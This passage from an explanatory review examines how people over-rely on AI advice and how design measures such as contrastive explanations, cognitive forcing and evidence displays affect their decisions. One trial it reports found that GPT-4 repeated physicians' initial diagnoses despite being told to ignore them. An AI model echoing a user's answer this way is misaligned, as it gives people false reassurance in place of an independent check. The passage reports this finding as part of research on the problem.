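People who had seen predicted foils got an average of 2.4 of the last five tasks right, compared with 2.0 for people who had seen unilateral explanations. The standardised difference was 0.35 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.60), so the benefit is probably real but could be small. Accuracy during the 14 tasks was similar in the two groups, at 56% and 58%, and the difference could be due to chance.

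The evidence that the foil has to be a likely human choice is weaker. Predicted foils led to more learning than random ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually suited the fictional person in some way. In medicine, a treatment picked at random would often be absurd, and a doctor would learn little from reading why the AI hadn't recommended it.

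The comparison with the group that had no AI may also make AI support look better than it was. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% or chose the same exercise on more than half of the tasks, but they describe this rule only for the AI groups, so they may have removed the weakest participants from those groups alone. The comparison between contrastive and unilateral explanations is more reliable, because the rule applied to both groups.

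The comparison helped participants more if they scored high on a questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking, the habit of weighing evidence against one's own beliefs. High scorers later got 52% of tasks right if they had seen predicted foils and 40% if they had seen unilateral explanations. For low scorers, the figures were 42% and 38%. Among participants with AI support, how competent they felt did not correlate with how much they had improved.

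It is uncertain whether professionals would learn as much. The participants were lay people who did one task in one session and took the final test straight afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether the learning lasted. They also had many simple facts to learn, such as which exercises improve flexibility. An experienced doctor already knows the textbook differences between two common treatments, so a comparison would have to cover something less familiar to teach her anything, perhaps a new drug or a rare interaction. Buçinca and colleagues expect less learning in tasks such as hiring, which offer fewer facts to learn.

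### Why did people accept as many wrong recommendations?

Participants could learn about exercise even when the AI's recommendation was wrong, because the explanations still contained true facts. Someone who read that pilates improves flexibility could use that fact in any later task. But to reject a wrong recommendation, a participant had to realise that another exercise would be better, and the explanation compared the recommended exercise with only one alternative.

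A predicted foil, the option that the explanation compared with the AI's choice, was never the right answer. When the AI was right, the foil was a common mistake. When the AI was wrong, the researchers had it recommend that common mistake and used the next most likely mistake as the foil. Suppose swimming would suit someone best, with a score of 2.4, while jogging scores 1.9 and boxing 1.2 (invented figures). The AI recommends jogging, and the explanation compares it with boxing. The comparison is correct, since jogging scores 0.7 points higher, but a participant could understand it fully and still have no reason to consider swimming.

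The foil also seems to have attracted people who rejected the recommendation. When participants chose something other than the AI's answer, they picked the foil more often if they had seen it on the screen than if they had seen a unilateral explanation. Scepticism is then less useful, because a person who suspects the AI is wrong may switch to the other wrong answer. Across all the groups with AI support, participants were right on only 14% of the tasks where the AI was wrong, the same as if they had guessed among seven exercises. People without AI got 29% of those tasks right.

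Some of the 58% who accepted wrong recommendations would have made the same mistake without the AI, because the researchers had chosen errors that lay people commonly make. Real AI errors may be less like the ones people make and so easier to notice, or they may concern things that no human reader can check.

Participants whose own answers were used as foils accepted 59% of the wrong recommendations, even though those who had answered correctly didn't face two wrong options. Someone who had correctly chosen swimming, for example, would see it compared with jogging. Buçinca and colleagues had expected a lower rate, because in earlier experiments with unilateral explanations, people followed less wrong advice if they had decided first. They suspect that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer is especially persuasive, and that this cancelled the benefit of deciding first. The medical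 students described earlier also lost confidence in correct diagnoses when GPT-4 explained a wrong one, even though its explanations didn't address their answers directly.

Persuasion is a plausible cause, but this experiment can't confirm it without another group that answered first and then saw a unilateral explanation. If that group accepted fewer wrong recommendations, the comparison would be the cause. If it accepted just as many, deciding first may not help much in this task.

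The simulated AI also made errors that its explanations could not expose. Its wrong recommendations came from the lay people's weights, but the reasons shown with them came from the expert's weights, which would have ranked another exercise first. The explanations were therefore not faithful to how the system had produced those recommendations. A real model, by contrast, might recommend resistance training for Natalie because it gives flexibility no weight. A faithful comparison with pilates would then mention muscle but not flexibility, and a reader who remembered that Natalie wanted to be more flexible might notice the omission. It is an open question whether people would catch such errors.

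Accepting wrong recommendations wasn't necessarily poor judgment, because even the group that learned most was right only 47% of the time without the AI, while the AI was right 71% of the time. Based on the published averages, people who saw the AI's choice compared with a predicted human choice accepted about 73% of right recommendations and 58% of wrong ones, and they would have been right more often if they had accepted every recommendation.

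People who kept learning might eventually know enough to spot the wrong recommendations, but 14 tasks were too few to find out. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using contrastive explanations only when the AI is confident in its recommendation, and for people who benefit from them. This would make sense if the AI's confidence were accurate, but if it were confidently wrong, people would see a persuasive comparison when it could do the most harm.

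### How well can a system guess the foil?

The human model in the exercise experiment was only moderately accurate. On choices it had not learned from, it correctly predicted which of two exercises a lay person would prefer 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lay people often disagreed with one another, so no single prediction could be right for all of them. A model trained on one doctor's past decisions might do better, but it would need enough decisions to learn from.

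The comparison is also harder to make when the most likely human choice is the same as the AI's. The human model and the expert's model agreed for 60% of 50 new fictional people. In those cases, the system had to compare the AI's choice with the human model's second choice, though the screen still described it as what "many people" would choose. A participant who had thought of the AI's answer herself then saw an explanation of a mistake she hadn't made.

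It is also unclear how much the human model adds. In another check, the human model's foil matched the AI's own second choice about 63% of the time. None of the five groups tested the simpler method of always using the AI's second choice as the foil, so the experiment can't show whether that would have taught people just as much.

Predicting what people would choose for themselves may not be the right goal. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) gave 200 people short stories about everyday actions to test how they work out the foil of a why-question, which is the alternative the asker has in mind. In one story, Frank wants cooler air, and Sally opens the window. One group decided which alternative someone asking "Why did Sally open the window?" had in mind, such as turning on the air conditioning. Other groups judged what was likely to happen next, which alternative was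 most similar to what happened, or what could have happened instead.

People's choice of foil, the alternative they compare an event with, correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82), followed by similarity (0.62) and what people expected beforehand (0.58). Before reading a story's ending, a reader might expect Frank to act. After learning that Sally opened the window, the reader wonders why Sally didn't do something else. A recommendation might change a doctor's question in the same way, though this is an extrapolation, since the stories were about people's actions and not about advice. The doctor might first think of a pulled muscle, read that the AI suggests a blood clot, and then wonder why it isn't pneumonia. An explanation based on a prediction of her first guess would compare the clot with the pulled muscle instead of pneumonia.

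Language models could guess the foil (the alternative the person has in mind) from the conversation, but the ones that Besch and Gerstenberg tested varied in accuracy. Given 15 stories with three possible foils each, Llama-3.1-70B picked the most common human answer in 12 and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two much smaller models did so in six and five, about what random guessing would give. Newer models may do better. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) relies on this ability, instructing a language model to predict the learner's likely foil and explain where the two lines of reasoning differ. Besch and Gerstenberg recommend that people state the foil in their question instead.

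An explanation that wrongly guesses which alternative a person has in mind can leave out the reason she needs. Winikoff wrote software that explains the actions of simple autonomous systems. In one example about fetching coffee, the full answer to why the system took its own staff card contained six reasons. The answer to why it took its own card instead of a colleague's contained only two, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own. The shorter answer is clearly better if the person was wondering about the colleague's card, but it doesn't help if she was wondering why the system didn't buy coffee from a shop.

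Winikoff tested such explanations on 104 people from an online panel, who read about six decisions by the pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They preferred the contrastive explanation for two decisions and the full explanation for two, with no clear preference for the other two. In one case where they preferred the full explanation, the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that people may not have considered tossing it.

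People who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than people who saw full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But they didn't trust the systems significantly more than people who saw no explanation, so the gap may exist because the longer, full explanations reduced trust. Winikoff assumes these systems deserved the trust, so the result can't show whether anyone became better at noticing a bad decision.

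Foils may be easier to choose in professions with written guidelines. Buçinca and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians wanted AI tools to explain why a suggestion departed from the standard of care. The guideline would then be the foil, and nobody would need to predict what a particular doctor was thinking. The comparison could also help the doctor reject bad advice, because the foil would often be a sound treatment. But the explanation would still favor the AI's suggestion, so she would need to check whether the reason for departing from the guideline applied to her patient.

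### Comparisons for ship's officers

A small study gives some idea of how experienced professionals react to such explanations. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) asked four deck officers to supervise software that steers a vessel away from collisions. The officers watched videos of four simulated encounters and decided whether to accept the manoeuvre that the software proposed. The screen compared that manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative, such as slowing down or turning to port.

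The software gives each possible route a penalty for collision risk, for breaking the rules of navigation, for straying from the planned course and speed, and for changing them abruptly. It proposes the route with the lowest total. To explain why it proposes this route over an alternative, it finds the penalty on which the proposed route has the biggest advantage. In an invented example, the proposed route gets 2 for collision risk and 3 for straying from the course, while the alternative gets 6 and 1. The proposed route has the lower total, 5 against 7, and the explanation is that it passes the other ship at a safer distance. The explanation omits that the alternative stays closer to the planned course.

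The explanation of Natalie's exercise was more balanced because it included a disadvantage of the AI's choice, which is that resistance training builds more muscle. An officer who cares a great deal about staying on course could use the same kind of information to decide that the software had the wrong priorities. The map and a table of courses and speeds did let the officers see some of these disadvantages for themselves.

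The officers generally found the comparisons useful for understanding the software, especially when several ships were involved. One officer ignored them in a simple encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. The officers were less sure that the explanations contained enough information to decide, and their answers suggested that reading the explanations added to their workload.

The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four rejections came in one encounter with two approaching ships, where the officers wanted to contact the other crews and choose a manoeuvre that would break one of the collision rules. The software's costs didn't account for possible agreements between crews, so comparing those costs could not have resolved the disagreement. The officers used their knowledge of seamanship to reject the proposal, as one would hope from independent judgment.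 But the researchers didn't define a right answer for each encounter, and no officers worked without the explanations, so the study can't show whether the comparisons improved their decisions.

One officer saw no point in comparing the proposal with slowing down, because ships rarely do that to avoid a collision. Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves, and one suggested that the software offer a first comparison that the officer could replace. Replacing it would correct a badly guessed foil, but would take time that an officer may not have when another ship is close.

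## Does deciding first, or being questioned, reduce deference?

Deciding before seeing an AI's advice can make people less likely to accept it when it is wrong, but the effect is unreliable. In the exercise experiment, people who had to choose first accepted wrong recommendations about as often as the others. In an earlier experiment about meals, steps of this kind cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. Questions that make people examine the advice have also had some success, though mostly with lay people. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, describe the results of measures against overreliance as mixed, and add that some seem to make it worse by implying that the AI suits the task better than it does.

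### A technique from medicine

Doctors often know enough to make the right diagnosis and still get it wrong, because they settle on an early idea or put the evidence together badly. Medical educators have tried to prevent this by teaching students about common errors in reasoning. They have also tried cognitive forcing, which adds a step that makes the doctor stop and think when deciding, such as completing a checklist, pausing before committing to a diagnosis, or explicitly ruling out one alternative.

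Buçinca, who led the exercise experiment, had earlier applied this idea to AI advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that steps taken at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than teaching does. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) adds that prompting doctors to reflect has worked better than other such steps, including checklists.

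People seldom study each explanation an AI gives them, according to Buçinca and colleagues. They form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and then follow it or not. Cognitive forcing is supposed to interrupt that habit. It can take several forms:

- Answering first. The person records an answer before the advice appears and can then change it, as in many experiments on reliance.
- Waiting. The person sees the case along with a message that the AI is still processing it. The advice appears after 30 seconds. By then the person may have an idea to test the explanation against.
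- Asking. The person sees the case and a button. The advice appears only if the person clicks, on the theory that people pay more attention to an explanation they have requested.

### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested all three forms on lay people from an online panel and analyzed data from 199 of them. For each photographed meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but contained fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and listed how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the meals, the AI missed the worst ingredient and suggested replacing a harmless one, a mistake participants could catch by looking at the photograph.

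The table shows how well people chose which ingredient to remove. The middle column combines results from two displays that showed the advice immediately, one of which also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

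Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people without AI did. The three forms of cognitive forcing didn't differ significantly from one another. The benefit was less clear for complete answers, which also required the right replacement. When the AI was wrong, people followed its whole suggestion on 30% of meals without forcing and 26% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

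Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also seem to have made less use of good advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the result this way, and the averages in the table support them. Those averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it, a loss of about 5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points. On those figures, forcing would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. If the AI were wrong in one case in 20, forcing would lower accuracy by about 4 points. A hospital might still accept that loss if following wrong advice did much more harm than rejecting right advice.

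People found the designs with cognitive forcing more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they were only slightly less willing to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), a difference that could be chance. Many later publications, including Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, also report that people disliked cognitive forcing, which is a stronger claim than these ratings support. There is better evidence for it in a correlation between the designs' ratings and people's performance. People tended to do best on the AI's errors when they used designs that they liked and trusted less.

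Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, meaning how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants into high and low scorers. With forcing, high scorers followed 57% of the AI's wrong suggestions, down from 77% without it. Low scorers followed 37%, down from 50%, but that drop wasn't statistically significant. On meals where the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers.

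Effortful thinkers therefore seem to benefit more, but low scorers also gained. When the AI was wrong, low scorers picked the right ingredient 26% of the time with forcing and 9% without it, nearly the same improvement as high scorers. High scorers liked and trusted the designs less when forcing was added, but low scorers showed no such dislike, so Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter steps might suit people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

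Two newer sources fit this pattern. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* (2026) describes experiments with puzzles and a chatbot in which people with a high need for cognition rejected wrong answers more often.

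### Should clinicians answer first?

BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) argues that a clinician starts to take responsibility for a case when she first tries to explain it. With chest pain, for example, the doctor has to keep many possibilities in mind, while the AI can only consider what someone has typed in. Of more than 42 million visits to US emergency departments for chest pain, only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The article warns that trainees who always see the AI's answer first will learn to supervise explanations without learning to build them. Nobody has yet tested whether this happens over many years by comparing trainees who answer first with trainees who don't.

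The evidence about immediate performance is better. The physicians who diagnosed skin disease deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgment, which supports answering first. But a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), found no overall advantage to doing so. Seventy US physicians spent an hour on up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to work as a collaborator. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group worked alone with ordinary reference sources, then pasted their answers into the chat and received the AI's analysis and a comparison of the two.

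Expert graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 82%, up from 75% before they consulted the AI. The 3-point difference between the groups could easily be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

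People who answer first may become attached to a wrong answer. This could explain the 8.9 points, but the physicians were willing to change their minds. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues found signs of another problem, in which the physician's first answer influenced the AI's analysis, even though they had told the model to ignore it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. A physician who gets the case wrong may then be reassured by a second opinion that partly repeats her mistake. Software could avoid this by producing the AI's analysis before it receives her answer and showing it to her afterwards.

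The trial can't settle whether answering first helps physicians reject bad advice, because it scored all cases together without separating right advice from wrong.

Answering first also took an average of 57 seconds longer, on cases that took more than ten minutes. That difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers left out six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. An extra minute and a half may be acceptable for a difficult diagnosis, but not for a radiologist who has only a few minutes for each scan. The ophthalmologists in *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), who gave their views on ways to keep AI advice from anchoring their judgment, were also concerned about lack of time.

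### Explanations in the form of questions

An AI can also make people think by turning its explanation into a question. In an example from Fischer and colleagues, a tool that attributes a patient's headache to flu could instead ask whether having a headache means that the patient has flu. The reader has to answer, and may notice that many other things cause headaches.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested this with 210 people who judged whether statements were logically valid. Some got the AI's verdict with an ordinary explanation, some got the explanation phrased as a question, and some got no feedback from the AI. People who saw questions were better at recognising flawed statements than either other group. They were also keener to check the information against other sources.

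However, the flaws were in the statements, not in the AI's advice. A question that points someone to a gap in an argument helps if the gap is really there. An AI that has misread a chest X-ray may ask the doctor whether well-expanded lungs rule out a collapse, and she may spend her time on that question instead of looking for the edge of the lung. So the experiment is good evidence that questions make people reason, but much weaker evidence that questions help them reject an AI's mistakes.

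Questions can also be about the decision as a whole. Fischer and colleagues drew up a set for clinicians by combining the kinds of question teachers use to encourage critical thinking with the questions people commonly ask about AI. A doctor choosing a treatment might have to consider whether a factor the AI emphasised is relevant, what information the AI lacked, or which treatments it overlooked. The team discussed the set with two medical and three educational researchers, who thought it would be useful, but hasn't tested whether it improves decisions.

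Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an experiment on predicting diabetes. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that combining explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a guide for designers, recommends placing questions beside an AI's output. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and recommends testing them on the people who will use the system.

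### Finding what could be wrong with the advice

A simple prompt is to ask for one reason the AI might be wrong. None of the designs reported in the 2021 experiment asked for such a reason, although Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, credit that experiment with showing that the prompt works. Their own experiment comes closer to testing the idea.

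In the study, 214 people reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing customer reviews or shortening a news article. For each task, participants saw the AI's plan and draft, and judged whether the work was ready to use. They then responded to a prompt and judged the work again. Three of the five plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), and the drafts followed the flawed plans.

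The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions. In the first, people chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it. In the second, they picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. The third combined both prompts, and the fourth had only a button to continue.

The prompt to identify an assumption reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more demanding. Combining the prompts was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought imagining a change to the plan was more helpful, so an organisation that chose a prompt based on staff preference might choose the less effective one.

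The assumption prompt may work because it gives people something definite to check. Suppose an AI plans to assess a grant proposal's budget by comparing it with last year's winners. A reviewer who has to name the assumption might realise that last year's projects were all much smaller. Asking her what would happen if the comparison failed doesn't direct her to that fact. It is less clear whether the prompt also makes people reject good work, because apart from a short warm-up, only one of the five tasks was free of errors.

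### An AI that argues the opposing case

Groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a member who must argue against whatever the others favour. This can lead to better decisions, but the role is unpleasant, and people argue poorly for views they don't hold. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) suggests an AI might play the role better. It describes an earlier experiment in which a language model joined groups making predictions about risk and challenged the conclusions they were reaching. The groups examined the information more carefully, and their decisions improved under some conditions.

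A devil's advocate helps only under some conditions, perhaps because it always objects. The fact that it objects is therefore no evidence that the group is wrong, and people have to judge whether the objection is any good. A language model can write a fluent case against a correct diagnosis as easily as against a mistaken one. The written rationales in the funding competition led people to accept bad advice, and a persuasive objection might likewise lead them to abandon good advice.

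*How to Explain in XAI* (Fregosi, 2025) plans to test a design in which two AI systems argue for different diagnoses, like lawyers in court, and the clinician decides between them. In another version, one system argues both sides. The arguments are meant to persuade and need not be entirely factual. Fregosi expects clinicians to feel more responsible for their decisions but to be less accurate than with a single recommendation, because resolving a conflict is harder.

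The plan is to recruit at least 50 clinicians and medical students. Each will decide ten cases, five with opposing arguments and five with a single recommendation that is right 80% of the time. Each person will therefore see only one wrong recommendation, which is very little for measuring overreliance. One of the two opposing diagnoses will always be correct, but in a real hospital both might be wrong, and a clinician judging between them might not think of a third.

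### Alerts based on a person's own decisions

The AI in all these designs assesses the case itself. A prototype called the Cognitive Shadow instead learns how a particular person usually decides and alerts them when a decision doesn't fit the pattern. It is meant to catch slips caused by tiredness or distraction. The alert comes after the decision, so it can't influence the person's first thoughts about the case.

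In *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support*, Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues (2025) tried it on a simplified version of a pilot's task. The 44 participants, all students or university employees, chose whether to fly through bad weather or take one of three routes around or over it. They could decide how to balance fuel against distance from the storm, as long as they had enough fuel and avoided the most dangerous zone. The system learned each person's priorities from up to 150 decisions. In 20 further cases, whenever the person's choice differed from the system's prediction, the system recommended the predicted choice, and the person could accept or refuse.

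For participants whose system had learned only from their ordinary choices, the first choice matched the system's prediction 72% of the time and the final choice 86%. That works out to between five and six alerts in 20 cases, and people accepted about half of them. It is unclear whether they were right to do so, because the researchers measured agreement with the system and many cases had no single right answer. Some alerts probably caught slips, but others may have appeared because the system misunderstood the person's priorities.

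Alerts based on a model of someone's habits could help experienced professionals stay consistent, but even a perfect model can't correct their regular mistakes. If a doctor regularly overlooks small lung collapses, the system will learn to overlook them too and won't alert her. It may also advise her to go back to her normal practice when she makes an unusual decision because the patient is unusual.

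### When prompts become routine

A doctor who gets an alert on every fourth case may soon dismiss the alerts without reading them, and she could treat any other prompt the same way. When she has to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, she can type the first thing that comes to mind. This is probably the most serious practical objection to cognitive forcing, but so far people have argued it but not tested it. Participants in the 2021 experiment finished in about 15 minutes, and sessions in the writing experiment and the GPT-4 trial lasted about an hour. All were too short to show what happens after months of daily use. *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022), a post on the Columbia statistics blog, advises caution about claims that such a small nudge has a big effect.

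The claim that professionals will put up with the inconvenience is also only an argument. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted by Communications of the ACM, thinks doctors and judges may accept extra steps because so much depends on their decisions, whereas ordinary users abandon systems that demand effort.

One way to keep prompts from becoming routine is to use them rarely. Buçinca and colleagues proposed using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, depending on how sure the AI is and how much the person enjoys effortful thinking. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* takes up the idea of varying the kind of support instead of keeping it the same for everyone throughout.

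*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a June 2026 trial of a lighter way to direct people's attention. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

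The lights gave physicians a reason to look harder at particular cases, though they didn't make anyone stop and think. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, where far fewer than half of the recommendations should contain serious errors. It also depends on whether the other models make different mistakes. If all the models misread the same case, the physician will see a green light beside a wrong answer and have even less reason to check it.

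## Is it better to show several options than one recommendation?

Showing several options has sometimes helped lay people reject an AI's wrong answers, but it has not clearly helped physicians. When lay people estimated house prices, those who saw evidence about every price range agreed with 53% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 74% among those who saw a recommendation. But critical care physicians chose the best treatment most often after seeing a single recommendation, and radiologists gained little from a list of five diagnoses. One likely reason is that the lay people saw evidence about every possible answer, while the physicians saw the AI's short list, which sometimes left out the best answer.

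### Evidence instead of recommendations

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes doing without AI recommendations. He describes two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but hardly ever offers an opinion. When Miller described the two friends during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Yet he argues that most AI tools are like Bluster, and that cognitive forcing only delays their recommendations.

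Miller calls the alternative "hypothesis-driven support". The person chooses a hypothesis, such as a possible diagnosis, and the AI shows evidence for and against it. The AI may also rule out unlikely options, as long as it leaves more than one. In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven diagnoses to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and position on the back support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. She can then look at melanoma in the same way.

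A contrastive explanation gives reasons for the AI's choice over an alternative. It still supports the AI's choice even when the alternative is a model's prediction of what a person would answer. It can't help a doctor choose between two diagnoses that the AI rates as unlikely.

Miller bases the proposal on research showing that experts tend to decide by quickly thinking of a likely answer and then testing it. In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Hypothesis-driven support should make that search easier.

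Miller recommends showing several options only for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to think about. It will probably take more mental effort than using a single recommendation. He also concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too.

### How to measure the weight of evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a working method. For each fact about a case, they calculate how strongly it supports or counts against a hypothesis:

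weight of evidence = log [ P(fact if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(fact if it is false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means the fact makes no difference.

Suppose a doctor wonders whether a patient with chest pain has a collapsed lung. The figures below are invented. The logarithms are to base 2, so each extra point doubles the odds.

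1. The pain began suddenly. This happens to 80% of patients with a collapsed lung and 10% of other patients with chest pain. The ratio is 8, and the weight is +3.
2. The patient has a fever. So do 10% of patients with a collapsed lung and 20% of the others. The ratio is one half, and the weight is −1.
3. The total is +2, so the two facts together make the odds of a collapsed lung four times higher.

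Adding the weights is valid only if the two facts are unrelated both among patients with a collapsed lung and among those without one. If sudden pain and fever tended to occur together, adding their weights would count some of the evidence twice.

The total also isn't a probability. If 10 of every 100 such patients have a collapsed lung, the odds start at 10 to 90 and rise to 40 to 90, a probability of about 31%. A doctor who sees a strongly positive total might forget that the condition was unlikely to begin with. Le and colleagues avoided this problem in their data by making all the answers equally common.

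People can also disagree with how much weight the model gives each piece of evidence. A model might treat dense hair in a skin photograph as strong evidence for a diagnosis, although hair has nothing to do with the disease. Le and colleagues point out that a clinician could disregard that evidence. She couldn't do that if she saw only a recommendation, because she wouldn't know that hair had affected it.

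### House prices

Le and colleagues tested the method on 302 lay people from an online panel. Participants saw six facts about each of 12 houses, such as its age and location, and judged how likely its price was to be low, medium or high. The AI was a simple statistical model, and the researchers chose the houses so that it was wrong about half of them. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another group saw no prediction but could see the evidence for and against all three price ranges.

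| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence about every price range |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 73.9% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with right predictions | 17.8% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared error of people's probabilities. All three differences were statistically significant, and both groups took about 18 minutes.

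People who saw evidence about every price range followed the AI less often than people who saw its recommendation, and they were better at distinguishing its right predictions from its wrong ones. They agreed with 76% of its right predictions and 53% of its wrong ones, a gap of 22 percentage points, compared with 8 points for the recommendation group. But withholding the recommendation may be enough to reduce overreliance, because a third group, who saw only the evidence for a hidden prediction, agreed with about as many wrong predictions (54%).

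The AI's high error rate also favoured hypothesis-driven support. Compared with a recommendation, this support increased the share of wrong predictions that people rejected by 21 percentage points, but it also increased the share of right predictions they rejected by 7 points. On these figures, it would produce more appropriate reliance overall only if the AI were wrong in more than about a quarter of cases.

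Hiding the prediction doesn't remove the AI's mistakes, because those mistakes also affect the evidence. When all answers are equally common, the model predicts the one with the highest total weight, so anyone who adds up the weights correctly will reach the same answer. Le and colleagues saw this happen when they asked 95 other people to explain their decisions. For one expensive house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one, and every participant chose medium.

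The evidence was more useful when it was mixed. For another house, the evidence supported a low price about as strongly as a medium one, and participants noticed this uncertainty, which a single recommendation would have hidden.

### An independent test

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In Germany, 375 lay people read 20 facts, such as age and education, about each of four people and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates. The researcher drew the cases from a pool of 20 people, and the AI, another simple statistical model, was right about 15 of them.

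Kornowicz thought Le and colleagues might have influenced their participants by showing some of the evidence from the start. In the new experiment, people in the hypothesis-driven group had to click a separate button to see the evidence for each side.

| Support | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation alone | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence on both sides, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
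| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on both sides, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score could be due to chance. Still, the hypothesis-driven group had the worst average, not much better than the 0.25 that people would score by answering "50%" every time. Only 63% of the group opened the evidence in every round, so some people didn't use all the help available. Those who opened both sides usually did so within a few seconds.

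This result doesn't directly contradict the one on house prices, because Kornowicz didn't measure how often people agreed with wrong predictions. Hypothesis-driven support also had little opportunity to help in this task, because there were only two possible answers. Evidence against one was evidence for the other, and there were no further hypotheses to explore. Participants had an average of 20 facts to weigh in under a minute, unlike in the rare and important decisions Miller had in mind.

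### How much evidence do people require?

Two people can be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistake. Suppose 50 of 100 chest films show a collapsed lung. One doctor detects 40 of the 50 and raises 10 false alarms. Another detects 45 and raises 15 false alarms. Both are right on 80 films, but the second doctor needs less evidence to decide that a lung has collapsed.

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell a signal from noise, measures this threshold as

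*c* = −½ × [*Z*(detection rate) + *Z*(false alarm rate)]

*Z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The first doctor's threshold is 0 and the second doctor's is about −0.38. A lower threshold means the doctor needs less evidence.

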